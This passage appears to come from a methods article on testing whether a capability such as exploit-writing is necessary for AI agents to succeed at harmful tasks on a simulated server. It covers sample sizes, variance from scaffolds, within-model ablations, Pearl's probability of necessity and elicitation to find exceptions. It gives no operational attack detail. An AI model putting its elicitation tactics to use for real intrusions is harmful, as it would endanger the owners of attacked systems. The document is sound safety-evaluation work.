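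| Chance of success per attempt (q) | Best number of attempts if a new model costs 10 runs | If it costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 15 |
| 5% | 17 | 41 |
| 1% | 42 | 114 |

If new models cost nothing to add, one attempt per model would be best. Otherwise, the best number of attempts depends on q, the share of attempts on which an exception succeeds. Nobody knows q in advance, so the evaluator has to decide how low a success rate is still worth detecting. If a new model costs as much as 100 runs, about 40 attempts per model is right for exceptions that succeed 5% of the time.

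### Why more tasks can stop helping

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in agents' results comes from models, tasks and scaffolds. Its main dataset has 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has grown since Kapoor and colleagues first described it. The runs cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The model count treats each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate model, so there are far fewer independent models. Only nine of the 54 have runs on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one.

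The table gives estimates from a hierarchical logistic regression with a term for each source of variation. Each estimate is that term's standard deviation in log-odds.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 |
| Pairing of task and scaffold | 1.03 |
| Pairing of task and model | 0.88 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 |
| Model | 0.78 |
| Pairing of benchmark and scaffold | 0.69 |
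| Combination of benchmark, model and scaffold | 0.55 |
| Pairing of benchmark and model | 0.52 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36 |

Tasks differ far more in difficulty than models differ in ability. These differences in difficulty don't affect a ranking when every model attempts the same tasks, so they don't always call for more tasks. How far a ranking can be trusted depends on the share of the difference between models' scores that would persist with other tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues call this share reliability. It is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from anything else that can change their order.

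More tasks average out only the variation that comes from tasks. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, three other terms remain, and squaring the standard deviations in the table gives

reliability = 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46

The 0.608 is for models. The other three figures are for benchmark and model paired, model and scaffold paired, and all three combined. With nine benchmarks, the benchmark-model and three-way figures shrink to a ninth of their size, and reliability rises to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues project almost the same improvement, from 0.44 to 0.75, when an evaluator spreads a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks.

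They also analysed each of the nine benchmarks separately. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any of them. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the order of the models changes with the scaffold. Rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) were already very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994.

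These figures are about rankings, and a poor choice of scaffold can distort a necessity claim more than a ranking. If a scaffold's lack of web access hurts every model equally, the ranking stays the same, so the reliability formula rightly leaves the effect out. But the missing web access could remove the only route to success for models that can't write exploits, leaving the lower-left cell empty. The estimated spread between scaffolds is as large as the spread between models, though very uncertain (95% interval 0.06 to 1.74). Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, which developers often designed along with the benchmark, so the sample may not represent what attackers would build.

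The dataset also has few repeated runs of the same model on the same task in the same scaffold, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate how much results vary between attempts. The evaluator needs that estimate to choose m.

### Changing the capability within one model

The invented example compares models that have the capability with models that lack it. An evaluator can instead change the capability within one model and compare the model with itself. The evaluator can remove a tool that the model needs for writing exploits, such as a debugger, or supply missing knowledge, for instance by giving a working exploit to a model that can't write one. The evaluator can also replace one component by having a weaker model write the code while the original model plans the attack.

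If the evaluator randomly assigns each run to one of the two conditions, the model, its family and its general ability are the same in both. This also fills a gap in the invented data, which include no strong model that can't write exploits.

Repeated runs become useful again because the capability now varies between runs of the same model. The best model in the invented example succeeded in 27 of 40 runs. Suppose it fails in all 40 further runs without the ability to write exploits. If removing that ability made no difference, the chance that all 27 successes would fall in the 40 runs with it is about 8 × 10^-12. Another 360 failures without the ability would lower the upper bound on this model's success rate in that condition from 7.2% to 0.7%.

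The experiment gives much weaker evidence when the model seldom succeeds even with the capability. The weakest capable model succeeded in two of 40 runs. If it then failed in all 40 runs without the capability, the result would be very little evidence of necessity, because there would be a 25% chance of both successes falling in the first set of runs even if the capability made no difference. Evaluators should start with the models that succeed most often.

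Generalising still takes many models. If all six capable models stopped succeeding without the capability, up to 39% of such models could still succeed without it, and lowering that bound to 10% would again take 29 models. But the evaluator can now test any model that succeeds at the harmful tasks, and doesn't have to find models that happen to lack the capability.

Such a change can affect other skills too. Without a debugger, a model may be worse at understanding the server's software and could fail for that reason. It might also still be able to write exploits, in which case its successes wouldn't show that the harm is possible without exploit-writing. The evaluator should measure exploit-writing and other relevant skills again after the change to check that only exploit-writing was removed.

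### Supplying a rule that the model can't guess

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a within-model experiment of this kind in *SkillCenter*. They had assembled a library of 216,938 "skills", short documents that tell an agent how to do something, and wanted to know when they help. For one test, they wrote 260 small tasks that each depend on an arbitrary convention, such as an invented checksum or number encoding, which only an accompanying document explains.

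Four language models from three companies attempted the tasks with and without the right document. They didn't all attempt the full set.

| Model | Tasks scored | Solved without the convention | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 210 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 210 | 0% | 99% |

Knowing the convention was necessary for every model, but it wasn't sufficient for Haiku. Sha and colleagues compared each model's two results on every task, so even Gemini's 43 tasks gave a p-value of about 5 × 10^-13. This p-value is legitimate because it describes the document's effect on one model's performance on these tasks.

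But the researchers had designed the tasks to require the capability. They chose conventions that nobody could guess and put the explanation in one place, just as the designer of a simulated server can make a working exploit the only way in. The zeros confirm that the tasks worked as intended, but they don't show that real tasks have no other route to success. An evaluator could still use such tasks to check the test procedure, alongside tasks with a known alternative route. If models without the capability never found the known alternative, their failures on the other tasks would be little evidence of necessity.

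In a second test, which used real information, the models had to give specific values, such as reagent doses, from 18 research documents in the library. They solved none of the tasks unaided and 61% to 78% when given the right document. Each model had only one attempt and no lookup tools. An agent with web access might have found some of the values in the published research, which would have shown that those tasks don't require the document.

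The experiment also included a placebo condition with three irrelevant documents of similar length. On ordinary programming and data tasks, Haiku's success rate was 87% with no documents, 83% with documents found by keyword search and 84% with the placebo. The extra text alone seems to account for most of the drop. An evaluator who changes a capability by editing the prompt needs the same control, because they could otherwise mistake an effect of prompt length for an effect of the capability.

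### The probability of necessity

Within-model experiments let researchers estimate Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity", the share of successful runs with the capability that would have failed without it. They cannot observe this share directly, because each run happens either with the capability or without it, but they can bound it using the success rates in the two conditions.

Let p1 be one model's success rate with the capability and p0 its success rate without it. At most a share p0 of all runs would succeed without the capability. So of the share p1 that succeed with it, at least p1 − p0 would have failed without it. Dividing by p1 gives

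probability of necessity ≥ (p1 − p0) / p1

A model that succeeds in 30% of runs with the capability and 3% without it has a probability of necessity of at least 90%. The lower bound is zero if the model succeeds more often without the capability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* derives this bound, which it calls the N-Score, for tasks with several prerequisites, where the evaluator changes one and holds the others fixed.

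The bound would be exact if the capability never turned a success into a failure, a condition called monotonicity. The paper doesn't assume monotonicity, and its results suggest that doing so would have been a mistake. The researchers gave models correct answers, incorrect answers or no answers to the earlier steps of a problem. On reasoning tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with incorrect answers than with none.

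The derivation assumes exogeneity, which means that whatever determines whether the capability is present is unrelated to the other causes of success. Random assignment ensures this for the change the evaluator makes. The paper also treats a model that received the correct answer in its prompt as equivalent to a model that has solved that step. This is doubtful for exploit-writing, because a model given one ready-made exploit can't adapt it when the server's software changes, whereas a model that writes its own might be able to.

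The result also depends on how the evaluator removes the capability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* found that supplying a wrong answer did more damage than supplying no answer in every category of prerequisite it examined. An evaluator who gives a model broken exploits would therefore probably get a higher N-Score than one who gives it none.

All these probabilities describe a single model. If no run succeeds without the capability, the estimated N-Score is 100%, which overstates the evidence because 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 7.2%. For the best model in the invented example, which succeeds 67.5% of the time with the capability, the probability of necessity could then be as low as 89%. With 400 failures, this lower limit rises to 99%. For the weakest model, which succeeds 5% of the time with the capability, 40 failures wouldn't rule out a probability of necessity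 of zero.

Even if the probability that a success needed the capability is 99%, one success in a hundred might not have needed it. That is good evidence that the capability matters to the tested model, but strict necessity requires the success rate without the capability, p0, to be exactly zero for every model.

### Searching for exceptions

Since one genuine exception refutes the strict claim, an evaluator can learn more by trying to produce one than by repeating a standard test. This requires elicitation, which means working to get a model's best performance through better prompts, more time, extra tools or further training. For the simulated server, the evaluator could take models that can't write exploits and give them a library of ready-made exploits, web access and an email account. Human experts could also suggest attacks that don't need a new exploit.

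Elicitation also reduces the number of models needed. With 40 attempts per model, if elicitation raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 5%, the number of models needed for a 10% bound falls from 89 to 33.

Changing the scaffold seems a promising way to search for successes, because Hardy and colleagues found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. If harmful tasks vary in the same way, a model that succeeds at one of them 1% of the time in an average scaffold would succeed about 7% of the time in a scaffold that suits the task two standard deviations better than average. The chance of seeing a success in 40 attempts would rise from 33% to 95%. Most scaffolds wouldn't suit the task so well, which is a reason to try several very different ones.

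The best models for testing whether a capability is necessary are strong at everything else. If none exists, the evaluator can take the most successful model that has the capability, remove that capability (for example, writing exploits), and tell the model to find another way in. A weak model could fail for many reasons, but this one has already shown that it can do the rest of the attack.

Further training may teach a model the missing capability. If a model learns to write exploits while training on server attacks, its later successes aren't exceptions to the claim that those attacks require exploit writing. The evaluator should measure the capability again after each round of training, and read the transcript of any apparent exception to see how the model got into the server.

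A deliberate search doesn't produce a random sample, so the formula for π no longer applies exactly. The formula overstates how common exceptions are among other models if the evaluator picked the models most likely to produce them, but it may understate the true share if the evaluator misjudged where exceptions are likely. It is safest to calculate the bound from a fixed set of models, all tested in the same way, and to report the search separately.

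### What an evaluation report should state

A report that supports a necessity claim should count the runs without the capability separately, because only those runs could have shown harm occurring without it. In the invented example, "400 runs" would be accurate but misleading.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Runs without the capability | 160, with no successes |
| Models | 4, each tested 40 times |
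| Model families | 2 |
| Tasks | 8, with 5 attempts per model |
| Scaffolds | 1 |
| How the evaluator measured the capability | Once per model, on a separate benchmark |
| Unit of inference | The model |
| Bound for that unit | Up to 53% of such models could succeed within 40 attempts |

The report should also explain how it counts models. Under Hardy and colleagues' method, one model with three reasoning-effort settings would count as three models, which would make the bound look much better than it should. Readers need to know which tasks the capable models solved, whether those tasks could be solved without the capability, and how the evaluator looked for exceptions.

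The unit of inference should match the claim. For a claim about new models, the report could state the result as follows: "Four models that can't write exploits, from two families, each failed in 40 attempts at eight tasks in one scaffold. If they are independent draws from all such models, up to 53% of those models could succeed under the same conditions." For a claim about new families, the corresponding figure is 78%.
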